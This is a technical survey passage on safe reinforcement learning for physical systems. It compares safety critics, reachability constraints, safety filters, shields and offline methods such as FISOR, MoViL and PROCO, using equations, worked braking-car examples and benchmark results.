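Each update moves the critic's estimate towards a temporal-difference target, as in Q-learning. It also raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers those for actions in the data. These two adjustments roughly cancel if the policy keeps to familiar actions, but the upward one dominates if the policy starts to favour an action the learner has rarely tried. The critic then treats that action as dangerous until there is data to show otherwise. This counters the errors that neural networks make on out-of-distribution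 actions. The technique comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that underestimates rewards for the same reason.

To act, the learner draws an action from its policy and draws again if the critic's estimate exceeds a threshold. If 100 draws produce no acceptable action, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F),

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, a round in which 1% of episodes failed gives a threshold of 0.0002. After a round in which 5% failed, the threshold is negative. No probability can meet it, so the learner takes the least dangerous action it can find at every step.

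The method also limits how far the policy can change in one update, because the measured failure rate describes the old policy. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is then at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and δ is the limit on the policy change. ε_C is the largest change in the expected number of failures caused by the new policy's choice of action in any one state.

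The last term can be large enough to make the limit useless. For example, if γ = 0.99 and δ and ε_C are both 0.01, the term is about 14, but a probability is at most 1. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate danger by about 0.14 on average. The designer can increase the overestimate, but then the learner rejects more safe actions.

### What growth like √T allows

The paper also bounds the total number of failures. If the permitted probability χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t as the number of samples t grows, the total after T samples grows no faster than √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The bound contains √T because the limits on χ add up over time, and the sum of 1/√t over T samples is about 2√T. Ignoring constants and the size of the state space, that allows 2,000 failures in a million samples and 20,000 in 100 million. The average failure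 rate falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, but the total keeps growing. By contrast, the barrier learner described earlier eventually stops causing damage because it permanently discards every action that has caused any.

Under a √T bound, half of the permitted failures can occur in the first quarter of training. This is acceptable for a robot that can fall early in training with little damage, but not for an aircraft, which might not survive its first failure. The bound also counts all failures equally, so it does not limit the damage from any single failure.

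The experiments do not test the theorem, because they keep χ fixed, at 0.03 in the main comparisons, and a fixed limit lets failures grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The theorem also leaves out neural network approximation error, the main cause of the failures at χ = 0 mentioned earlier.

The method reduced failures in five simulated tasks, including driving a car around traps, pushing an upright block without toppling it and walking on four legs. Its failure rate was up to 50% lower than that of earlier methods. Two of the earlier methods also reached almost zero failures per episode, but much later in training. With χ = 0, the average failure rate came close to its target only after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each. The walking robot started with a controller that could already keep it standing, because the task was too hard to learn from scratch.

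### Showing the critic some failures first

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tackled the early failures by deliberately causing and recording failures, then training the critic on them before the learner began its task. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent in various parts of the environment and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. When the task was to pull one block out from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements once it was close enough to topple something.

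The method then uses two policies. The task policy optimizes only for reward. When the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over to reduce the risk. The critic and both policies keep learning during the task.

When the recovery policy overrides an action, the learner records the outcome as though the task policy's proposal had caused it. For example, if the task policy proposes driving straight at a wall and the recovery policy turns left, the task policy learns that proposing "straight" leads to a left turn and the reward that follows. Without this relabelling, the learner rarely completed the block task, because the task policy could not connect its proposals with their effects.

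Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations during training, after adding one to each count. Their method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best in six simulated tasks, and three times higher on a surgical research robot that had to reach within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. More successes can also raise this ratio, but they report that most of the difference came from fewer violations, with success rates similar to those of other methods.

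The ratio doesn't count the failures deliberately caused beforehand to make the recordings for pretraining. The comparison is still fair, because every method with a safety critic received the same recordings. In the block task, pretraining used 20,000 recorded transitions, though 1,000 worked nearly as well. Skipping pretraining made the results much worse. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining hurt them much less, so most of the information the critic needed was already in the recordings.

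In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger. The recovery policy failed either because it was not skilled enough or because no action could have prevented a violation from that state. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a human supervisor at that point. This would help only if the warning came while the violation could still be avoided.

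### Training with a reachability constraint

Both methods estimate the probability that the current policy will fail. Other methods put the safety value function itself into the training problem. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides starting states into safe states, where V(s) ≥ 0, and unsafe states, where V(s) < 0. From the safe states, the policy must maximise reward while keeping its own worst-moment margin at or above zero. From the unsafe states, where no policy can meet that constraint, it ignores reward and maximises that margin.

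*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced RESPO, which extends this approach to random outcomes. It replaces the sharp division with the probability that a policy will enter the region where it cannot satisfy the constraint. Ganai and colleagues, who developed RESPO and wrote the survey, report a proof that training converges to a locally optimal policy if its components learn at suitably different speeds. The proof applies to the final policy and does not limit the number of violations during training.

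Rao and colleagues merge reward and safety in a single value. Leaving out the disturbances that their version also handles, their equation for an action with reward r is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(s) } + γ min{ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), Q_safe(s, a) },

where Q_safe is the safety value of the action if the current policy acts afterwards. The safety value caps the reward that an action can promise. If γ is close to 1, an action worth 500 in future reward but with a safety value of −2 has a joint value of about −2, so the learner prefers a safe action worth 300.

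The cap can also hide differences between safe actions. If two actions are worth 300 and 50 but both have a safety value of 5, both get a joint value of about 5. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the safety margin by a large number K. Their proof of optimal performance requires K to be at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ), where R is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value that the learned safe policies achieve before scaling. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. As δ approaches zero, the required K grows without limit. In practice, Rao and colleagues increase K by trial and error as far as numerical stability allows.

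Rao and colleagues prove that once the joint values describe a safe policy, further learning will not make that policy unsafe. The proof also covers values close enough to such a point, which move towards it. This is useful late in training, but it does not limit failures before the values get that close. The proof applies to values stored in tables, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break its strict guarantee.

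The reported violations were mainly measured after training. Over 1,500 test runs on each of 11 simulated tasks, with an opponent disturbing the robot, the average cost was at most 0.03 per run. Costs during training are also plotted for four of the tasks, and they settle near zero.

If an obstacle lies straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both be safe, but their average leads into it. A policy that draws actions from a single bell-shaped distribution tends to blend the two. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) instead uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action through several small corrections and can keep both routes available. In states that the safety critic rates as safe, the corrections move the action towards high reward among the actions the critic accepts. In other states, they move it towards a higher safety value.

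The safety of this policy depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates. Li and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within e of the true safety value, the policy can exclude all unsafe actions by accepting only those with an estimate of at least e. In their experiments, they accept any action with an estimate of at least zero, and they have no way to establish e. They call accurate online learning of the critic an open problem.

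They also reran earlier methods on two simulated tasks with a speed limit. The table gives the average number of steps above the limit in each episode after training:

| Method | Training steps | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability-constrained RL | 1 million | 14.5 | 391.7 |
| RESPO | 10 million | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching | 1 million | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The 391.7 is an average over five training runs, two of which ended with a policy that broke the limit at almost every step. A reachability constraint evidently does not ensure safety when the critic is wrong. Safe Score Matching's costs peaked within the first 100,000 steps, so its excellent final figures do not reflect its failures during training. Speeding in a simulator does no harm, but if the limit had been there to protect a motor, the motor might have burned out in that first tenth of training.

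### Filtering while the learner explores

A safety filter that works before training begins can protect the learner from its first action onward. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* separates training into two phases. In the first, a backup policy learns the fastest way to reach the base set described earlier. Each practice run ends when the system reaches the base set or fails, so this phase can include many failures. These can all happen in simulation, because the method assumes known, deterministic equations of motion.

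In the second phase, a task policy learns with a filter attached. At each step, the filter calculates where the backup policy would lead and chooses the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposes. An action is permitted only if the backup policy can still return the system to the base set without failure. The theorem guarantees safety for any task policy, even an untrained one, if the model is exact and the system starts where the backup policy can return it safely to the base set. The guarantee would not cover, for example, a gust that the equations leave out.

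The published results measure safety after training. A simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop whose upper part lay above a three-metre ceiling. With its safety filter on, it never flew above the ceiling in 10,000 test episodes across ten training runs. Under two methods based on expected cost, it stayed below the ceiling in only 59% and 70% of episodes. Without the filter, the trained quadrotor flew above the ceiling in every episode. The task policy had learned to rely on the filter, so an engineer who trains this way must also deploy the filter.

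When a robot trains in the physical world, someone also has to return it to its starting point. Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Base*, built a filter that also brings the system home by a deadline. It uses a reach-avoid value that depends on the time left. The value is at least zero if the system can be in the target region at the deadline without failing on the way. The region the learner can explore shrinks as the deadline approaches. A drone with a top speed of 10 m/s could be up to 600 metres from its charging station with a minute left, but only 200 metres away with 20 seconds left, ignoring the time it needs to turn and slow down.

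The filter applies the control barrier condition to this value and makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies it. Begzadić and colleagues tested it on a simulated cart with a pole that the learner had to swing upright. A forbidden range of angles made only the clockwise swing safe, and the cart had to return to a small region by the end of each 15-second episode. They report violations during training, averaged over five repetitions:

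| Learner | Unsafe training episodes |
|---|---|
| No filter | 99.437% |
| Filter that only avoids failure | 0.563% |
| Filter that also returns to the target region | 0.070% |
| Same filter, with each episode starting where the last one ended | 0.000% |

The first row overstates the filters' benefit because the simulator did not stop or penalise a learner that entered the forbidden region, so the unfiltered learner had no reason to avoid it. The last row is more impressive because nobody had to reset the cart between episodes. With filtering, rewards over the first ten seconds were close to those of the unfiltered learner. However, Begzadić and colleagues computed the value function from the exact equations of a system with only four state variables, so the learner did not have to learn anything about safety.

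### Does filtering limit final performance?

A filter might prevent the learner from finding the best policy by blocking useful experiments or by confusing the learner with overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect filter does neither. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in the safe set.

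They treat the filter as part of the environment, as the relabelling in Recovery RL also does in effect. The theorem has three parts:

1. The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the task policy proposes.
2. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one.
3. A policy within ε of the best reward in the filtered environment is, when it runs with the same filter, within ε of the best safe policy.

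The third part follows from two properties of the filter. It does not change safe actions, so the learner can still follow the best safe policy and earn its full reward. It also makes every other policy safe, and no safe policy can earn more than the best one. The highest reward with the filter therefore equals the highest reward possible without failure.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the filter and the environment's rules do not change over time, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that rewards are bounded. The result concerns the limit of training, so it gives no estimate of how long learning will take. The second part helps only with algorithms that converge, and many neural network methods are not guaranteed to.

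A filter that is safe but too strict can reduce the final reward. The cautious filter from the earlier car example assumes the brakes deliver 4 m/s² when they can deliver 5, so the car starts braking 50 metres from the wall instead of 40. More training under that filter cannot recover the lost 10 metres. The quadrotor results show the same effect. Replacing a hand-designed backup policy with the learned one let the filter permit more manoeuvres, and the average position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres, with no violations in either case.

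Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or follow a circle at speed inside a square wall. Both filters used a safety critic and a fallback policy trained beforehand. One relied on the critic's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came safely to a stop. The simulating filter had no violations during training in five repetitions of each task. The critic-based filter had some, but fewer than a standard or a constrained learner. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered learner. On the circle task, training with the simulating filter was also faster, probably because the task rewards driving towards the wall and the filter prevents those wasted attempts.

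Rao and colleagues got much worse results with filtering. In ten of their 11 tasks, a policy with a safety filter earned less than their joint policy. On one hopping task, it earned 1,170 and the joint policy earned 3,267. These results are consistent with the theorem, which assumes a perfect filter and a converged learner, but they suggest that a learned filter can be far from perfect in a difficult environment.

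### Where the first filter comes from

A perfect filter requires the exact safe set, which means the sign of V in every state. The theorem therefore assumes the function that the learner was supposed to find. Begzadić and colleagues obtained this function from known equations. Oh and colleagues trained theirs by trial and error in a simulator, so the zero violations in their task training exclude any failures that occurred while the filter was being learned. They argue that this learning has to happen only once, because one filter can protect any number of task policies as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. Reusing the filter would spare a fleet of robots with many jobs from repeating those failures, but it does not prevent failures while the first filter is being learned.

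The usual reply is that a crude filter may be enough to begin with. Begzadić and colleagues plan to start from a conservative guess of the value function and improve it during operation. Oh and colleagues' simulating filter can work even with a poor fallback policy. It rejects an action if the fallback fails to stop the car in the simulation, so a poor fallback restricts the car's actions without making it less safe. The quadrotor's filter works the same way, and an engineer has to certify only the small base set. However, both filters need an accurate model to predict what the fallback policy will do.

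A crude filter is safe only if it errs on the strict side. Suppose an engineer assumes that the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s², so the car, travelling at 20 m/s, starts braking 50 metres from the wall. The first hard stop shows that the brakes actually deliver 5 m/s². The engineer can then let the car approach to 40 metres before braking, and the car has never entered a doomed state. If the engineer had first assumed 8 m/s², the car would have started braking at 25 metres and hit the wall at about 12 m/s.

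Relaxing the strict filter is safe only if the brakes work as well in the newly permitted states as in those already tested. Stops that begin 50 metres from the wall end 10 metres short of it, so they do not test the last 10 metres of road. If that stretch were slippery enough to reduce braking to 4 m/s², the strict filter would still be safe, but a car that began braking at 40 metres would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The engineer could discover this with low-speed braking tests there, which the strict filter permits. But no permitted test would reveal a change that occurs only in states the filter forbids, such as a change in an aircraft's behaviour close to a stall.

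## Can recorded data replace exploration?

Offline learning uses a fixed set of recorded data, such as recordings of past flights when it would be too dangerous to let a learner stall an aircraft. The learner takes no actions during training, so it adds no exposure to danger, and it can learn from failures that have already happened. On a small simulated system, a recent method used offline learning to find the boundary between safe states and those from which failure is unavoidable, with error rates below 1%. However, offline methods can only learn about actions tried by the behaviour policy, which is the policy or mixture of policies that produced the recordings. The usual learning rule tends to rate untried actions as safe.

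### Why the usual update fails offline

Q-learning values a state by the highest value it estimates for any action available there. Some of those actions may be out-of-distribution, meaning that the recordings contain nothing like them. The network still outputs a value for such an action, but no data support that value.

Suppose a doomed state has a true value of −0.5. Every action recorded there led to failure, and the network has correctly learned values of −0.5 or less for all of them. For one action that nobody ever took, it outputs +0.5. The maximum picks this number, so the state counts as safe. Now take an earlier state with a margin of 3, from which every action leads to the doomed one. With γ = 0.99, the discounted update gives

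0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.525,

although the correct result is −0.465. One step earlier, the estimate is 0.55. The error spreads backwards without fading.

An offline learner cannot try the promising action, fail and lower its estimate, as an online learner would. Taking the maximum over actions also favours overestimates. If ten untried actions each have an independent 10% chance of a wrongly positive estimate, there is a 65% chance that at least one makes the state look safe. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, there are infinitely many untried actions.

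### Pessimism about untried actions

One remedy is to make the network rate untried actions as dangerous. The conservative safety critic described earlier does this during exploration. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a model of the recorded behaviour to keep value estimates from exploding outside the data. However, offline training collects no new data that could correct excessive pessimism, so a safe action missing from the recordings stays forbidden.

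In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate artificial examples of what the learner should avoid. They first score each recorded state-action pair by the worst cost in the next few steps of its recording, discounted by 5% per step. A threshold of 0.5 flags pairs up to about 14 steps before a failure with a cost of 1. They then train a generative network to produce state-action pairs with a requested score, and use a classifier to pick out the unsafe ones. To obtain out-of-distribution pairs, they request scores beyond the range of the data and keep the pairs that the network cannot reproduce accurately. Finally, they train one critic to give all these pairs a high cost and another to give them a low reward.

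The choice of threshold determines how far ahead the method looks. In a simulated car task, looking one step ahead led to 2.4 times the permitted cost. Looking 14 steps ahead reduced the cost to 2% of the limit, but the reward fell from 1.03 to 0.67. In a task with a four-legged robot, looking 24 steps ahead instead of 14 halved the reward and reduced the cost only from 7% of the limit to zero.

The score describes what happened after an action, rather than the best that could have happened. A point gets a bad score if the driver crashed ten steps later, even if braking at that point would have prevented the crash. The method is also pessimistic only about the pairs that the generator produces, which may not include the action whose value the critic later gets wrong.

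Familiar actions can also lead to unfamiliar states. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* criticises conservative Q-learning for restricting only actions. A program might choose only treatments that clinicians have used, but in a sequence that puts a patient in a condition missing from the records. Its method therefore constrains the whole trajectory to stay within the data.

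### Learning only from recorded actions

Expectile regression avoids estimating the values of untried actions. It fits V(s) to the values of the actions recorded in s, with a parameter τ that sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At τ = 0.9, the squared error of an underestimate counts nine times as much, so V(s) settles towards the top of the recorded values. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is their average, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest of them.

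Suppose half the actions recorded in a state have a safety value of +10 and half have −10. Their average is 0, but with τ = 0.9 the expectile is +8. If only one action in ten has the value +10, the expectile is 0, and if fewer do, it is negative. So a moderate τ marks a safe state as unsafe when few of the recorded actions there were safe. This makes a filter too strict, unlike the error caused by the untried action, which makes it too lenient.

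Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) built FISOR on this idea in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. FISOR uses the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues, but replaces the maximum over actions in the next state s′ with the expectile V(s′). Every quantity in the update comes from the recordings or from values fitted to recorded actions.

FISOR learns the safety values, the reward values and the policy separately, because errors in one can destabilise the others when they train together. The policy imitates recorded actions, giving some more weight than others:

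- In a state with V(s) ≥ 0, an action's weight grows exponentially with its advantage in reward, but is zero if the action's safety value is negative.
- In a state with V(s) < 0, reward has no influence, and the weight grows with the action's advantage in safety.

The policy is a diffusion policy of the kind described earlier. At each step, it proposes 16 actions and takes the one with the highest safety value.

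Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When they replaced the safety value with an ordinary sum of future costs, the cost in a simulated drone task rose from 0.55 to 5.12 times the limit, while the reward fell. Summed costs cannot be negative, so a perfectly safe state has a value of exactly zero, which a network rarely outputs. Small errors then make much of the safe region look unsafe. In another task, the cost rose from 0.26 to 4.61 when the policy no longer learned to recover from unsafe states.

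Proposing 16 actions may be too slow for a controller that must act quickly. In *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) train a policy that needs to propose only one. They first train a flow model, which turns random noise into an action in several small steps, to imitate the recorded behaviour. They then train a second network to produce similar actions in a single step. Staying close to the flow model also keeps this network away from out-of-distribution actions.

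Tayal and colleagues also change how the policy learns to weigh safety against reward. Many methods subtract a penalty for unsafe actions from the reward, so a large reward can outweigh a small violation. If an action has a safety value of −0.1 and the penalty weight is 10, the penalty is 1, and an extra reward of 5 more than offsets it. Safe Flow Q-Learning uses a gate instead. If the critic gives the proposed action a negative safety value, the update only makes the action safer. Otherwise, the update only optimizes for reward.

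The resulting policy chose actions 2.5 times as fast as the comparable generative methods, though it took longer to train. In a simulated boat task, it avoided every obstacle from 500 random starting states. It had the lowest costs in all five robot tasks with a speed limit. However, the gate relies on the critic, so if the critic wrongly rates an action as safe, the gate directs the policy towards reward. Tayal and colleagues therefore use held-out data to adjust the critic's threshold afterwards.

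### A sequence of shrinking sets

FISOR still has to discount, which moves the boundary between safe and doomed states. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a method called MoViL. It learns a series of sets instead of a single value function:

- K₀ contains every state outside the failure set.
- Kₖ₊₁ contains every state in Kₖ from which some action leads back into Kₖ.

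Kₖ is thus the set of states from which the system can avoid failure for at least k more steps. With one-second steps, the doomed car at 30 metres and 20 m/s drops out of the set at K₃, the same round in which its estimate turned negative under value iteration. For cars at up to 20 m/s, the sets stop shrinking at K₄ because none needs more than four seconds to stop.

Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to exactly the safe set if K₀ includes its own boundary, the available actions form a closed and bounded set, and outcomes vary continuously with the state and action. The proof needs no discount. If the learner stops early, the current set errs on the lenient side because it still includes doomed states that are more than k steps from failure.

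To learn Kₖ from recordings, MoViL labels each transition 1 if it caused no violation and ended in the learned version of Kₖ₋₁, and 0 otherwise. A network then learns to predict the label from the transition's starting state. The labels are 0 or 1 however distant the failure, so they do not shrink as values do under the sign-preserving discount described earlier.

Let p be the probability that a transition recorded in a given state has the label 1. If outcomes are certain, a state belongs in the set if any action leads back into the previous set, so even a small p is evidence of safety. MoViL therefore gives positive labels a weight of τ and negative labels a weight of 1 − τ. A perfectly trained network then outputs

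τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)).

| Share of safe transitions, p | Output at τ = 0.9 | Output at τ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.166 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.668 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.957 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.995 |

Wang and Zhang use τ = 0.995, which multiplies the odds of a positive label by 199. If one in ten transitions from a state is safe, the output rises to 0.957, while a state with no safe transitions stays at 0.

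The output is no longer a probability, so MoViL converts it back by reversing the effect of τ and then fitting a correction on trajectories that the network did not train on. A state stays in the set if its estimated p is at least a chosen minimum, p_min (0.1 in the main experiments). Without any correction, this means requiring an output of at least 0.957. With perfect learning, τ would therefore not affect which states stay. It only gives rare safe transitions more weight during training.

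A state wrongly kept in the set can still be removed in a later round, but a state wrongly removed can never return, and its removal can cause earlier states to be removed too. MoViL therefore keeps any recorded state that was followed by k steps without a violation, regardless of the network's output. The process stops when further rounds barely change the share of held-out states that remain in the set.

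### What the recordings must contain

Wang and Zhang also prove how much of the safe set the method can recover. Let C be a region outside the failure set in which, from every state, the behaviour policy stays with probability at least α. Suppose the estimates of p are never more than ε₋ too low or ε₊ too high. If

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then every learned set contains C and contains no state outside the true Kₖ. The limit of the learned sets lies between C and the true safe set.

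From a state outside the true Kₖ, no action leads back into the previous learned set, so p is 0. The estimate is then at most ε₊, which is below p_min, so the state drops out. For a state in C, p is at least α, so the estimate is at least α − ε₋ and the state stays. For example, p_min = 0.1 satisfies the condition if α = 0.2 and neither error exceeds 0.04.

For the braking car, the recordings must therefore include hard braking. At 41 metres and 20 m/s, the car can still stop in time, but only if it brakes at more than about 4.7 m/s² for the next second. If past drivers chose braking rates evenly between 0 and 5 m/s², only about 6% of the recorded actions from this state were hard enough. That is below p_min, so MoViL drops the state unless it is a recorded state from which the car went on safely. At 45 metres, the share is about 27%, so MoViL keeps the state. The learned safe set is smaller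 than the true one, but a filter using it would still be safe.

The assumption that outcomes are certain is more serious. Suppose that whatever a drone does in one gusty spot, it has a 20% chance of staying there and an 80% chance of crashing. If the spot is in one set, 20% of its transitions are labeled 1 in the next round. That is more than p_min, so the spot stays in every set, although the drone's chance of surviving ten steps there is about one in ten million. MoViL also scores each action before allowing it, and it would reject every action in that spot. But it would approve an action that always leads there, because the spot counts as safe.

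The error bounds must also hold in every round and for every state in the current set, including states unlike any in the recordings. Nobody can check this from the recordings alone. The theorem gives sufficient conditions on the data and accuracy, but it does not guarantee that a trained network is that accurate.

### Which error matters more

Wang and Zhang tested MoViL on a Dubins car near a round obstacle. They collected 200,000 transitions and computed a reference safe set on a fine grid. They then classified 60,000 test states, about half of them near the obstacle. Overlap is the number of states in both the method's safe set and the reference set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

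| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 minutes |

FVI discounts in a way that preserves the sign of the value, and it needs the car's equations of motion.

MoViL clearly has the best overlap, but FISOR has the better result for a safety filter because it classified no unsafe state as safe. Wrongly rejecting a safe state makes the car take a detour, while wrongly accepting a doomed state leads to a collision. The 0.42% error rate may also understate the danger in use, because the errors probably lie close to the boundary, where a task policy that keeps seeking reward spends much of its time.

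FISOR's caution also has a drawback, because excluding one safe state in 18 may block the only way past an obstacle. A fairer comparison would raise MoViL's threshold until MoViL also accepted no unsafe states, then count the safe states it rejected. FISOR's discount can only make states look safer than they are, so its strictness probably comes from the expectile, which mixes the values of bad recorded actions with those of good ones.

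The test suited offline learning unusually well. The recordings began in random positions, many near the obstacle, and the steering was either random or at its limit. They therefore contained many collisions and many of the sharp turns that narrowly avoid one, both of which would be rare in recordings of a careful driver. The test also provides little evidence about distant failures, because the overlap levelled off after about ten rounds, or one second of driving, and discounting does little harm over such short periods.

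### Results on benchmark tasks

For harder systems, researchers have no exact safe set to compare against, so they measure how often the final policy breaks the rules. Most use DSRL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots and cars that includes unsafe runs. They divide each episode's total penalty for violations by a limit and count a policy as safe if the average result is 1 or less.

Zheng and colleagues tested seven methods on 26 tasks, and only FISOR stayed within the cost limit on all of them. FISOR aims for zero violations, but its average cost rounded to zero on only seven tasks. On one task, where a car pushes a box, its average cost was 0.89 times the limit of 10, or about nine units per episode.

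Wang and Zhang compared MoViL with six other methods on 17 of these tasks, eight with simulated robots and nine with driving, at a limit of 10. The table includes CPQ, which treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe, and two methods that restrict a generative policy, LSPC and GSCO:

| Method | Robots: reward | Robots: cost | Driving: reward | Driving: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
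| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

MoViL and GSCO stayed within the limit on every task, and MoViL had the lowest average cost in both groups. Too much pessimism can hurt reward. CPQ, for example, had low costs on the nine driving tasks but negative reward on all of them.

Part of MoViL's success comes from imitation. Its task policy copies the most rewarding fifth of the recorded runs whose cost was within the limit. Two networks then score each action the policy proposes, and MoViL takes the action if the lower score is at least 0.99. Otherwise it chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates, none of which has to pass the safety check. On the robot tasks, imitation alone earned the highest reward, at a cost close to the limit. Always choosing the lowest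 predicted cost earned a much lower reward and still incurred a higher cost than the complete method. The learned safe set therefore helps MoViL decide when to switch to the action with the lowest predicted cost. Results on three tasks changed little when the safety networks were trained on only a quarter of the data.

Tao and colleagues report that their pessimistic method had an average cost of 0.08 and a reward of 0.72 on nine robot tasks, compared with 0.25 and 0.48 for FISOR. These rankings are less certain than they look, because FISOR's results vary widely between studies. On a task where a four-legged robot runs along a corridor, FISOR's average cost was 3% of the limit in Zheng and colleagues' tests, 76% of a limit twice as high in Wang and Zhang's tests, and 231% of the limit in Tao and colleagues' tests. All three groups averaged over only 20 episodes for each of three training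 runs. A policy with no failures in 60 episodes could still fail in nearly one episode in 20.

### Counting instead of extrapolating

When a system has a limited number of states, recorded data can support a statistical safety guarantee even if outcomes are random. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) count how often each recorded action led to each next state. They put an interval around each estimated probability, wide enough that all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals with a chosen confidence. Their shield, a type of safety filter, permits an action only if, under the most dangerous probabilities within those intervals, the system can still reach a target without failure with probability above 1 − θ.

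For an action with N records, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

√( log(2/δ) / (2N) ),

where δ is the permitted chance of error for a single transition. Suppose the system has 1,000 possible transitions and the designer wants 90% confidence in all of them together, so δ is 0.0001. An action that never failed in 100 records might still fail with a probability of up to about 22%. With θ = 0.2, the shield would forbid it if all its other outcomes were perfectly safe, and about 125 clean records would be needed to permit it. With θ = 0.01, it would take about 50,000. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods may give narrower intervals.

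One method uses the shield to improve an existing policy from data recorded while that policy was running. The earlier method it builds on keeps the old policy's choices wherever data are scarce, which is safe only if the old policy was safe. The shielded version removes forbidden actions from the old policy as well.

Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. In the largest, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst ten runs with the shield had a better average than the full set of runs without it, at every data set size. The shield helped most when data were scarce. With plentiful data, runs with and without it usually reached similar rewards.

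The guarantee requires the designer to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely those transitions are. This knowledge solves the problem of untried actions, because the shield can use the worst outcome that the known transitions allow. The guarantee also requires every state to have a permitted action. In the experiments, when no action in a state met the threshold, the shield allowed the least dangerous ones, and the guarantee does not cover those states.

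The guarantee also doesn't account for risks the system has already taken. Suppose an action has a 19% chance of immediate failure and otherwise leads to a perfectly safe state. With θ = 0.2 and enough data, the shield permits it every time. A policy that takes ten such risks has only a 12% chance of avoiding failure. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a stronger result for a shield that also works from sampled transitions. With high confidence, every policy this shield permits is safe as a whole, and the shield permits every policy that is safe under the learned model.

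### Recordings that stop before the crash

All these methods except the shields learn which states are dangerous from recorded failures, so failures must already have happened. Operators of expensive machines try to prevent such failures. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose supervisors stop it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. Its recordings end in states that look safe, though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the supervisors had not stopped it.

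PROCO creates the missing failures artificially. It first learns several models of the system's motion from the recordings. A large language model then turns a written description of the safety rule into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. PROCO instructs the language model to make the program stricter than the real rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe. This lets PROCO find failures within a few simulated steps, before errors in the motion models build up. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates short runs with some random variation in the actions and keeps the runs that end in a violation. For the simulated steps, it assumes the worst of the motion models' predictions. A method such as FISOR then learns its safety values from both the recordings and these artificial failures.

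Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the recordings for 17 simulated tasks and trained FISOR on the rest. It exceeded the cost limit on every task, with an average cost of 10.7 times the limit. With PROCO added, it stayed within the limit on 15 tasks, and its average cost fell to 0.60 times the limit. The average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. When all the unsafe recordings were restored, PROCO still reduced costs but also lowered reward.

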